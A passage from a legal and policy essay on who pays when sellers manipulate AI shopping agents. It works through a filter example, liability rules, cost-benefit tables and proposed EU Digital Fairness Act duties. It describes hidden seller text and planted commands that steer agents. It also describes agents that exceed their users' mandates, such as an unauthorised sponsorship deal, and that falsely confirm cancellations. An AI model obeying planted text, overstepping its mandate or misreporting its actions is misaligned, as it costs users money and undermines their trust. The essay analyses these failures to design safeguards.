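*Comparative Fault and Fraud*, an article in the Arizona Law Review, proposes a compromise in which courts reduce a careless victim's damages instead of rejecting the claim. The victim would recover something, but if a user were found 20% at fault, the seller would keep $17.40 that it obtained by lying. The English rule is preferable when the seller aimed its lie at software because software might accept it as true. If the line was only a forgotten compatibility note, the seller was at most careless, and comparing fault makes sense. The developer told no lie, so it can raise the user's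 carelessness in either case.

### Limiting the loss

Claimants can't recover a loss that they could reasonably have avoided after learning of the problem. Lawyers call this the duty to mitigate, although breaching it only reduces the claimant's compensation. In English law, fraud victims have this duty even when they sue the fraudster, but only once they have discovered the fraud.

The filter user discovered the plan on day 75. If they do nothing and the seller takes another $29 on day 90, they should bear that loss, but the seller should bear it if it obstructed their attempt to cancel. A user who asks the agent to cancel and receives a false confirmation, as happened in Liu's tests, has also acted reasonably. The duty doesn't reduce a lying seller's liability for the charges on days 30 and 60, because the user didn't yet know about them. A developer can argue that the user should have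 known about them from the unread statements.

### When one business has paid for another

Suppose the developer refunds the whole $87, and a court finds the seller 80% responsible and the developer 20%. The developer can recover $69.60 from the seller through contribution, a claim between parties that are liable for the same loss. Indemnity shifts the entire amount, usually because a contract provides for it or because the other party was the real wrongdoer. A single claim for $69.60 is too small to justify a lawsuit, but a developer that has refunded 1,000 such orders has a claim for $69,600.

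English courts can order a liable party to contribute any fair share of the loss, up to a full indemnity. Many American states deny contribution to a party that caused the harm on purpose, so in those states a seller that lied and then refunded its customers couldn't recover part of the cost from the developer that failed to catch the lie.

A business can normally claim contribution only from another business that was also liable to the user. If section 230 protects the marketplace from the user's claim, the developer probably can't recover from it either. Contracts can fill some of these gaps. A marketplace can require sellers to indemnify it and hold back part of their takings as security. A developer whose agent clicks through ordinary web pages usually has no contract with the seller, but the two companies can agree on one when they set up a direct data connection. In the EU, the Digital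 Content Directive lets a developer seek redress from businesses earlier in its own supply chain, such as the maker of a faulty model, but the filter seller isn't in that chain.

These rights are worthless if the seller is insolvent or has vanished. The user's recovery then depends on whether the developer owes only its own share or the entire loss. With proportionate liability, the developer pays $17.40 and the user loses the remaining $69.60. With joint and several liability, the user can collect all $87 from the developer, which bears the risk that the seller will never reimburse it. In an extreme example from Nguyen and colleagues, a defendant with 1% of the fault has to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss. English law generally makes wrongdoers who cause the same damage jointly liable. American states vary, and some impose full liability only on a defendant with most of the fault.

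That example looks unfair to the defendant, but the filter developer failed to guard against the very kind of trick the seller used. In such cases, the American Law Institute recommends that the careless party also be liable for the deliberate wrongdoer's share. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. In their experiment, telling participants about such rules rarely moved their verdicts across a liability threshold, so jurors seem unlikely to distort their findings to avoid the result.

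Whoever knowingly wrote the hidden line may have to pay even if the company has failed, because in the *Standard Chartered* case the House of Lords also held a company director personally liable for his own fraudulent statements. After a successful chargeback, the seller's bank normally absorbs what an insolvent seller can't repay.

### The cheapest preventer

Comparative fault and contribution divide a loss by blame. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), favoured placing the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, since that party then has a reason to prevent the next one. Wagman, who founded an AI company, suggests this test for agent purchases and cites the introduction of chip cards as a precedent. Card networks placed certain losses from counterfeit cards on whichever party hadn't adopted the technology, which gave shops and banks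 a strong incentive to upgrade. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies a similar principle, making the agent's provider responsible for orders outside the user's authorisation and for missing logs.

An invented example shows how the test works. Out of 100,000 orders, sellers manipulate 1%, and each manipulated order costs its user $87, for a total loss of $87,000. The developer can install a program that screens pages and baskets for $20,000. Alternatively, users can check every order themselves, at a cost of 25 cents each in time, or about 45 seconds at $20 an hour. For each precaution,

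net gain = orders × share manipulated × loss per order × share prevented − cost.

| Precaution | Cost | Share prevented | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers act honestly | Almost nothing | 100% | $87,000 | About $87,000 |
| Developer screens orders | $20,000 | 70% | $60,900 | $40,900 |
| Users check orders | $25,000 | 50% | $43,500 | $18,500 |

On any realistic assumptions, the seller should be the first to bear the loss, because leaving out a lie costs almost nothing. But making sellers repay only the users who complain won't stop them. If one manipulated user in four complains, the sellers refund $21,750 and keep $65,250, so deterring them requires fines or damages above the amount refunded.

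The developer's lead over the users is less secure:

| Changed assumption | Net gain from screening | Net gain from user checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40,900 | $18,500 |
| Only 0.4% of orders manipulated | $4,360 | −$7,600 |
| Only 10,000 orders | −$13,910 | $1,850 |
| Screening prevents only 40% | $14,800 | $18,500 |
| A user check costs 2 cents | $40,900 | $41,500 |
| Screening also stops 5% of honest orders, costing users $5 each | $16,150 | $18,500 |

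The number of orders matters because the example treats screening as a fixed cost, while the cost of user checks grows with every purchase. Below about 47,000 orders, user checks are the better precaution. A small developer could avoid the fixed cost by renting a screening service and paying per order. Screening could become less effective as sellers learn to evade it.

Having users check every order after screening would cost more than it saves. Screening leaves $26,100 of losses, and if users caught half of that, they would save $13,050 at a cost of $25,000. It would make more sense for the agent to ask users only about orders with a recurring charge. If there were 5,000 of those, the checks would cost $1,250.

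A more basic objection is that most of the $87 passes from the user to the seller rather than being destroyed. If only $30 of each loss is real waste, such as unwanted filters and postage, screening saves society $21,000 at a cost of $20,000, and user checks cost more than they save. That difference may matter to economists, but it shouldn't matter to a court deciding who must repay the user, because the seller has no right to the money. Ignoring the transfer would also overlook what sellers spend on inventing tricks and the sales that honest competitors lose. The calculation is still a poor guide to exact shares of a loss, but it is more useful for deciding which precautions to require. Comparing the basket total with the user's limit, for example, costs so little that it would be justified on almost any figures.

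### Proposals from the literature

One proposal treats the user as the principal and the software as something like a legal agent. Under American agency law, a principal is liable for a legal agent's wrongs if they fell within the agent's actual authority or the principal later ratified them. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds that rule helpful for some harms caused by people who use AI agents, and suggests a comparable rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise those agents. Making users responsible encourages them to give clear instructions. However, a principal can seek compensation from a human agent who disobeys, while a user can't recover the loss from software because it has no money.

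A real dispute shows what that can cost. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Users would be better protected if the company providing the software were the legal agent, an alternative discussed in Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025).

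Strict liability would make the developer pay even if it was careful. Product liability often works this way, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains, although courts judging a design may also consider whether a safer one existed. A New York enforcement attorney said at a banking conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

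The most obvious objection to strict liability is that it could raise prices, but the invented figures suggest that users would still save money on average. A developer that screened orders and refunded the remaining losses would spend $46,100, or 46 cents per order. Without screening or refunds, users lose an average of 87 cents per order, and the loss falls on a few of them instead of on everyone. Users might also become careless if they expected a refund for anything they regretted. Covering only orders that break a recorded limit would address much of that concern, because users would have to set limits to benefit. Experience with payments is also encouraging, as the Consumer Bankers Association credits the 1978 law that limited consumers' liability for unauthorised transfers with giving people the confidence to adopt electronic payments.

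The strongest objection is the effect on competition. For a developer with 10,000 orders, refunding all $8,700 would be cheaper than buying the $20,000 program, so it would pay 87 cents per order while its larger rival paid 46 cents. Busch warns that uniform rules could burden independent agents unnecessarily. If independent agents left the market, users would depend more on agents run by large retailers, which might favour the retailers' own goods. Shared screening services and insurance could narrow the cost gap between small and large developers.

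Under shared liability, courts divide the loss according to each party's role. Kolt cites the legal scholar Miriam Buiten, who argues that developers and users should share the loss because neither fully controls an autonomous system. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) adds that developers should state each party's role in advance to prevent disputes. Yao would use the log to find where the agent departed from the task the user authorised. California's AB 316 already stops companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, though they can still argue that someone else was at fault.

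Shared liability can produce the fairest result in a large case, but working out the percentages would cost far more than $87. Fixed presumptions would be cheaper. For example, the developer could owe a full refund when an order breaks a recorded limit, unless it proves that the user approved the order after a specific warning. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the common view that AI's unpredictability makes existing liability law inadequate. The filter case partly supports him, since a court can see that nobody compared $63 with $40 without understanding the model.

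Insurance and compensation funds would pay users before anyone had settled who was to blame. *Delegation Rights* suggests that developers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond, a sum set aside to cover claims. *Decentralized Governance of Autonomous AI Agents* (2024) also proposes letting consumers insure their own agents. Consumer insurance makes sense for someone who delegates large purchases, but for a $34 filter it would mostly mean charging users for protection against other people's misconduct.

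The main danger of any such scheme is that it weakens everyone's reason to prevent losses, especially if careful and careless developers pay the same premium. Insurers can base premiums on each developer's record, but they have little data on manipulated agents so far. A fund is easiest to justify for losses caused by sellers who can't pay or can't be found. Britain has a similar arrangement for road accidents, where motor insurers jointly compensate victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. In the invented example, a levy of 26 cents per order would cover all losses remaining after screening, and a smaller levy would be enough if the fund recovered money from the sellers it could trace.

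## Writing disclosure duties for sellers and agent developers

Refunds and compensation funds deal with a loss after it happens, while a disclosure duty can prevent the loss if it gets a fact to someone who can still act on it. A workable duty has to specify who tells whom, what they tell them, when, and in what form. If the duty were only "The seller must disclose the subscription," the filter seller could claim to have met it, because the listing showed the plan's box and the agent received the $63 total.

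### What a seller should tell an agent

The law already specifies much of what sellers must disclose. Before a consumer in the EU orders online, the seller must show the total price, the length of the contract and any minimum term. For a subscription, the total must include the cost per billing period. ROSCA requires similar disclosures in the United States. These rules are designed for a person looking at a screen. An agent can use the same facts more reliably if the seller provides them as labelled fields: the amount due today, whether any charge repeats, how much and how often, the date of the next charge, and how to cancel.

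Disclosures work better as data fields than as sentences because ordinary code can read fields. A sentence about the plan goes to the AI model, which also reads the false line about the fit and may give it more weight. A field that marks a charge as recurring can go straight to a program that checks it against the mandate and stops the order if the two conflict. Text elsewhere on the page doesn't affect that program.

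The seller should send the fields before the agent releases any payment, and again whenever the basket changes. A dishonest seller would find it hard to profit from false entries. If the filter seller had declared a single payment of $34, the agent could have issued a payment token for $34, and an attempt to collect $63 would have failed. A seller with a stored card number could still take the extra money, but the user could prove the overcharge by comparing the declared price with the amount charged.

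An agent can read 40 pages of terms for every purchase, but it may not weigh them well. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the order and prominence of true facts were enough to change what agents bought. Lawmakers may be tempted to require far more detail because agents can read the long terms that people mostly ignore. But longer disclosures give a dishonest seller more places to put a misleading sentence, and when the agent has to consult its user, something still has to reduce the 40 pages to a few lines.

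Detail does help when the agent needs it to follow the user's instruction, such as when checking whether a filter fits. A sensible rule would require sellers to fill in a few fields and keep the full terms at a fixed address where the agent can look them up. One required field could state whether the product works without a subscription. The filter seller would then have had to either contradict its hidden line or repeat the lie in a field that a regulator can search across thousands of listings.

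### The same facts for agents and people

Requiring sellers to give agents and people the same facts would address the hidden line more directly. The rule should cover facts but not wording, because image descriptions and structured data legitimately restate what the page shows. It could read: "A seller must not give an agent a statement about a product, its price or its terms that contradicts what a human visitor sees, or that matters to the purchase and that a human visitor cannot readily find."

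A seller could satisfy the second half with a link to a readable copy of what agents receive. The link would also work for direct data connections, which have no page for people to compare them with. A seller with a true but hidden product test would only have to let people see it. The filter seller would have had to show people a claim that the manufacturer's compatibility list disproves.

An authority could check compliance by visiting a listing once in an ordinary browser and once with an agent, then comparing the facts shown to each. It should use popular agents on ordinary home connections, since a seller that recognised the authority's own software could show it an honest page.

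Disclosure still can't stop a planted command. A seller that hides the words "choose this product" won't disclose them, and an accurate price next to the command doesn't cancel it. Ersoy and colleagues found that warnings to agents do little even against ordinary dark patterns. In the filter case, the agent already had an accurate total but lacked a check protected from the false line's influence. The law therefore also needs to ban such commands, and disclosure duties are useful mainly because they make breaches easier to detect.

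### What the Digital Fairness Act would require of developers

Articles 3, 26 and 27 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) deal with software that makes contracts for consumers. In *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, Tamim (2025) summarised Busch's earlier warning that the Act would be outdated from the start if it ignored agents. Dolejš reports that Busch now considers these articles the most innovative part of the proposal and thinks the disclosure duty should keep agents from becoming "double agents".

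Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can make decisions and act on them with legal effect for its user, for example by entering into a contract, even if no human steps in. The definition depends on what the software can do, so an agent is covered even if its user approves every purchase. Article 3 doesn't use the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so the law firm Bristows, which Dolejš cites, thinks it may also cover simpler shopping tools that follow fixed rules. A program that reorders printer ink when stocks run low could therefore count.

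An assistant that only recommends products and sends the user to a shop's checkout probably falls outside the definition, because it does not conclude the purchase itself. Developers might leave the final click to the user to avoid the new duties. The user would then at least see the seller's checkout, but would lose the right under Article 26 to be told about the developer's commission.

**Article 26: the autonomy settings.** The article applies to any trader that offers such a system to consumers, which includes a retailer with its own shopping assistant as well as an independent developer. The trader must provide clear, accessible controls. On first use, the consumer must actively choose one of three settings:

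1. Confirm every contract that the agent proposes.
2. Confirm only certain contracts, which the consumer defines by criteria such as a maximum price. The choice can also expire after a set time.
3. Confirm nothing, so that the agent makes contracts alone.

The developer must confirm the choice on a durable medium, meaning a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can change the setting at any time.

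These settings determine when the agent must ask for confirmation, but they don't clearly cover what it must never do. If the filter user had chosen the second setting and required confirmation above $40, the agent would have had to ask about the $63 order. If they had chosen the third setting and typed the instruction "at most $40, no subscription", Article 26 might not have required the agent to ask, even though the order broke both conditions. Parliament could fix this by stating that the third setting removes confirmation only for orders within the mandate.

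**Information before confirmation.** Before asking for approval, the agent must give the key pre-contractual information, including the price and the seller's identity. The renewal terms belong on the same screen, since the $63 total doesn't show them. Legal 500 links this duty to settings that involve confirmation. A user who lets the agent act alone would therefore not see this screen, even though nobody else is checking the purchase.

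**Payments and conflicts of interest.** Under Article 26(4)(b), if anyone pays the developer to propose a contract, or if the developer's ties to the seller create a conflict of interest, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, regardless of the user's setting. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) mention sponsored suggestions and a merchant's product preferences as examples. Legal 500 concludes that an agent funded by user subscriptions could act alone, while one funded by commissions, affiliate fees or sponsored placements would have to ask each time.

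A retailer's own agent would probably have to ask every time too, since owning a shop seems to give a developer a conflict of interest just as taking a commission from it does. If so, the rule would remove one advantage that large retailers' agents could otherwise have over independent ones.

Article 26 doesn't apply to financial services, so an agent that earned a commission on a loan or an insurance policy would have no duty under it to disclose the commission and ask the consumer about it. Other EU rules on selling financial products may require disclosure, but they don't give the consumer these three settings. If an agent buys a washing machine together with breakdown insurance, Article 26 might cover the machine but not the insurance, even though the insurance is the part most likely to be added by a pre-ticked box.

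Article 27 lightens information duties when software acts for both the seller and the consumer, because a seller can't display a prominent notice when there is no screen. But most online shops accept orders without human involvement, so a broad reading could extend the lighter rules to nearly every purchase by an agent. It would be safer to relax only the rules on how sellers disclose information. The seller would still have to send every required fact as data, and the developer would have to keep the facts and pass the important ones to the user.

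### The commission in the filter case

The agent's developer in the filter example earns a commission on the sale, so Article 26(4)(b) would very probably have required the agent to stop and ask. An agent has to propose an order before it can complete one, so the developer could object only weakly that sellers pay it for completed orders and not for "proposing" them. The developer also earns more on larger orders. At the 5% rate assumed earlier, it earns $1.70 on the filter alone and $3.15 on the filter with the plan, plus $1.45 for every renewal if the commission continues.

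The question might have exposed the plan, depending on what the screen showed. "Filter, $63, we earn a commission" would have shown that the order exceeded the limit, but not that it included a recurring charge. A user who remembered asking for a $40 filter would probably have looked further. If the agent had written its own explanation, it might have repeated the seller's lie that the filter needs a plan to fit, and the user might have approved both. The best screen would list the filter at $34 and the plan at $29 a month as separate contracts, each with its own button.

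Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, an account of work by British regulators, uses the term "action bundling" for an agent's tendency to carry out several consumer decisions at once. It questions whether consent is still meaningful when this happens. A single approval of $63 would raise the same problem. Separate buttons would take the user a few seconds longer and make it much harder to subscribe by accident.

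Approving the purchase could also leave the user worse off, because it would weaken their claim against the developer and make it harder for them to deny authorising the payment. It would help them against the seller only if the approval screen had repeated the seller's lie.

The rule would have helped the filter user largely by accident, because it depends on how the developer earns its money, not on whether the seller manipulated the agent. If the developer had charged the user $10 a month instead of earning a commission, an agent on the third setting could have bought the same plan from the same page without asking.

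### Labels, off buttons and protocols

Bartholomew and Becher propose audited labels for agents, and an off button. A label can reach users while they are still choosing an agent, earlier than the DFA's conflict notice. It could state who pays the developer, whether code outside the model enforces spending limits, and how often the agent bought unwanted extras in a standard test. An audit makes those statements more credible, but the results can go out of date within weeks because developers keep replacing their models. The label should therefore show the tested version and a date, and expire after a substantial update.

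Labels also fit existing British policy. According to TLT's *Agentic AI CMA publishes guidance on consumer law and DMCCA risks*, businesses must not mislead consumers about what an AI agent can and can't do. With a standard test, the regulator could compare a developer's claims with the results.

An off button is useful when an agent is making a bad purchase or someone has taken control of it. It would have done little for the filter user on day 75. The seller was already charging the card directly, so switching off the agent would not have stopped the payment due on day 90. The user would have needed a list of the subscriptions the agent had started, with a way to cancel each one.

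Busch suggests "compliance by protocol", which would build legal duties into the technical standards that agents and sellers use to communicate. For example, a checkout standard could reject any order with a recurring charge unless the seller had filled in the amount and the next payment date. A shop that uses a large software supplier would get this check in an ordinary update. In *The Digital Fairness Act and the future of EU consumer law*, Busch points to the commerce protocol launched by Google and others as a possible standard across sectors, and argues that the law should be equally "agent-ready".

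Protocols are the cheapest way to deliver the facts, but they can check only that a field is filled in, not that its contents are true. They also don't cover agents that click through ordinary web pages. Who writes them also matters, because Google, Shopify, Walmart and Amazon all have a commercial interest in which facts an agent receives and how prominently those facts appear. Legislators should decide what the fields must contain and leave the format to the companies, with independent developers and consumer groups involved in the work.

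### Telling the seller that an agent is present

A seller can adapt its disclosures to an agent only if it knows it is dealing with one. Some sellers also want to know so that they can refuse the order. Freshfields notes that the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law recognised this interest, because disputes may arise over the validity of a contract the user never agreed to. If agents identified themselves, it would be harder for a marketplace to take an agent's order and later object that an agent placed it.

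A dishonest seller could use the same information to raise the price or add a hidden line. Secrecy offers only limited protection, since Kang and colleagues showed that sellers can learn to recognise agents by their behaviour. But if an agent announced itself on arrival, the seller would know for certain what it was dealing with, in time to change the first page.

As a compromise, agents could browse public pages without announcing themselves, then identify themselves when they log in or place an order. The seller would have shown the listing before learning that the visitor was an agent, but would still know whom it was dealing with before taking any money. The identification should name the developer and software version but not reveal the user's identity until the seller needs it.

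The agent should send the user's relevant limits to the seller after the seller has committed to a total but before payment. A seller that learns of a $40 limit too early has a reason to charge $39.99. If it never learns of the limit, it can plausibly claim it thought the order was authorised.

### Receipts, logs and warnings

The Portuguese consumer group DECO complains in its *Position Paper DFA* (2025) that people often don't know that an automated system has made a contract for them. EU law already requires sellers to confirm an online contract on a durable medium. When an agent makes the purchase, the law should require the seller to send this confirmation directly to the user, since an agent that misunderstood the order may also misreport it. The confirmation should list every item and, for each recurring charge, give the next payment date and a link to cancel.

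The developer should send its own receipt that compares the order with the mandate: "You asked for at most $40 and no subscription. The order cost $63 and includes a subscription at $29 a month." Code should generate this text from the seller's order record, because Liu's cancellation tests showed that a model's own account isn't reliable enough.

A receipt on day 1 could have saved the filter user $58, and a reminder shortly before day 30 would have given them another chance to cancel. The DFA would require a reminder when a free trial ends, and the trial would become a paid contract only if the consumer then expressly agreed. In the collection by Busch and colleagues, Busch regrets that this rule excludes trials with a symbolic price, such as one euro. It also excludes the filter plan, which cost the full $29 from the start. Extending the reminder to the first renewal of any subscription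 started by an agent would close both gaps for agent purchases.

Developers should keep the records needed for a rerun for at least 13 months, the usual European deadline for disputing an unauthorised payment. Storage for that period would cost less than a quarter of a cent per order, assuming 30 screenshots of 300 kilobytes each and a price of two cents per gigabyte a month. Privacy is a more serious concern, because the screenshots may show addresses and past purchases. The duty should cover only sessions that lead to an order, and developers should not be allowed to use the records for advertising.

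A developer that finds a manipulative listing should report it to the marketplace and the consumer authority, and warn users who bought from it. If this duty begins only when the developer "knows" of manipulation, developers have a reason not to look for it. A duty to investigate could begin when several orders from one listing break their users' limits in the same way. Developers should be able to withhold technical details from the public while the marketplace removes the manipulative text, so that other sellers don't copy it.

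### Too many questions

Domínguez de Olazábal warns that the DFA could repeat the experience of cookie banners, where companies made legitimate consent requests hard to get through and the resulting frustration became an argument against the law itself. She is criticizing the proposal's approach to addictive design, which relies largely on letting users turn features off. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Article 26 is better in one respect, because the user must choose a setting before the agent buys anything. But the conflict rule could produce the stream of requests she describes.

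Suppose an agent places 200 orders a year for one user. Sellers manipulate two of them, and ten orders, including those two, contain a recurring charge. If a commission forces the agent to ask the user to confirm every order, only one confirmation screen in 100 concerns a manipulated order, and most people will learn to press "yes". If the agent asks only about recurring charges, one screen in five concerns a manipulated order. This favours asking less often and only about riskier orders, though the gain disappears if sellers switch to manipulating one-off purchases.

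For that reason, a commission at the same rate from every seller should require a clear disclosure when the user signs up and on each receipt, but not a confirmation for every order. A higher rate from one seller, or a payment for a better position, is different because it gives the developer a reason to prefer that seller. The DFA's stricter rule is easier to enforce, since an authority only has to find a payment, and it is worth keeping if developers turn out to hide differences in their rates.

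Small firms would have most of the same duties as large ones. The DFA would apply to traders of every size, and Dolejš writes that size would matter only when an authority sets a penalty. A few compulsory fields would cost a small seller little if its shop software supplies them. An independent developer faces a bigger problem, because it may depend on commissions while a larger rival can fund its agent from subscriptions or another business. Requiring confirmation only when commissions are unequal would help, as would free testing tools from the regulator. Exempting small developers from spending limits or receipts would be a mistake, because a user loses the same $87 whatever the developer's size.

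### An illustrative set of duties

The rules below are illustrative and don't come from any legislature. They assume the law also bans false statements and planted commands aimed at agents.

| Duty | What it would have changed in the filter case |
|---|---|
| Before payment, the seller sends the total due today and the amount, frequency and next date of every recurring charge as labelled fields. | Ordinary code could have detected both the $63 total and the subscription. |
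| The seller gives agents no material fact that people can't readily find, and none that contradicts the visible page. | The hidden line would have been a breach even if no person had read it. |
| Whatever the autonomy setting, the agent asks before it places an order outside the mandate or starts a recurring charge. Code builds the screen from the seller's fields. | The agent would have stopped, and the user would have seen the plan as a separate item at $29 a month. |
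| The developer discloses its commission at sign-up and on each receipt. The agent also asks before an order if the seller pays a higher rate or pays for its position. | The user would have known that the developer earned more from the plan. With a uniform commission, this duty alone would not have exposed the plan before payment. |
| The agent identifies itself at login or when ordering, and sends the relevant limits once the seller has fixed the total. | The seller could not have claimed that it thought the user wanted a subscription. |
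| The seller sends a receipt directly to the user, and the developer sends a comparison of the order with the mandate. The seller also sends a reminder before the first renewal. | The user would probably have cancelled before paying the later $58. |
| The developer keeps the page as received, the agent's actions, the mandate, and the software version and settings for 13 months. | On day 75, a tester could have checked whether the agent received the line and, if the model was still available, rerun the purchase. |
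| After several similar breaches of users' limits, the developer investigates the listing and reports any manipulation it finds. | The filter user would have benefited only if earlier customers had met the same listing. Later customers would have had a warning. |
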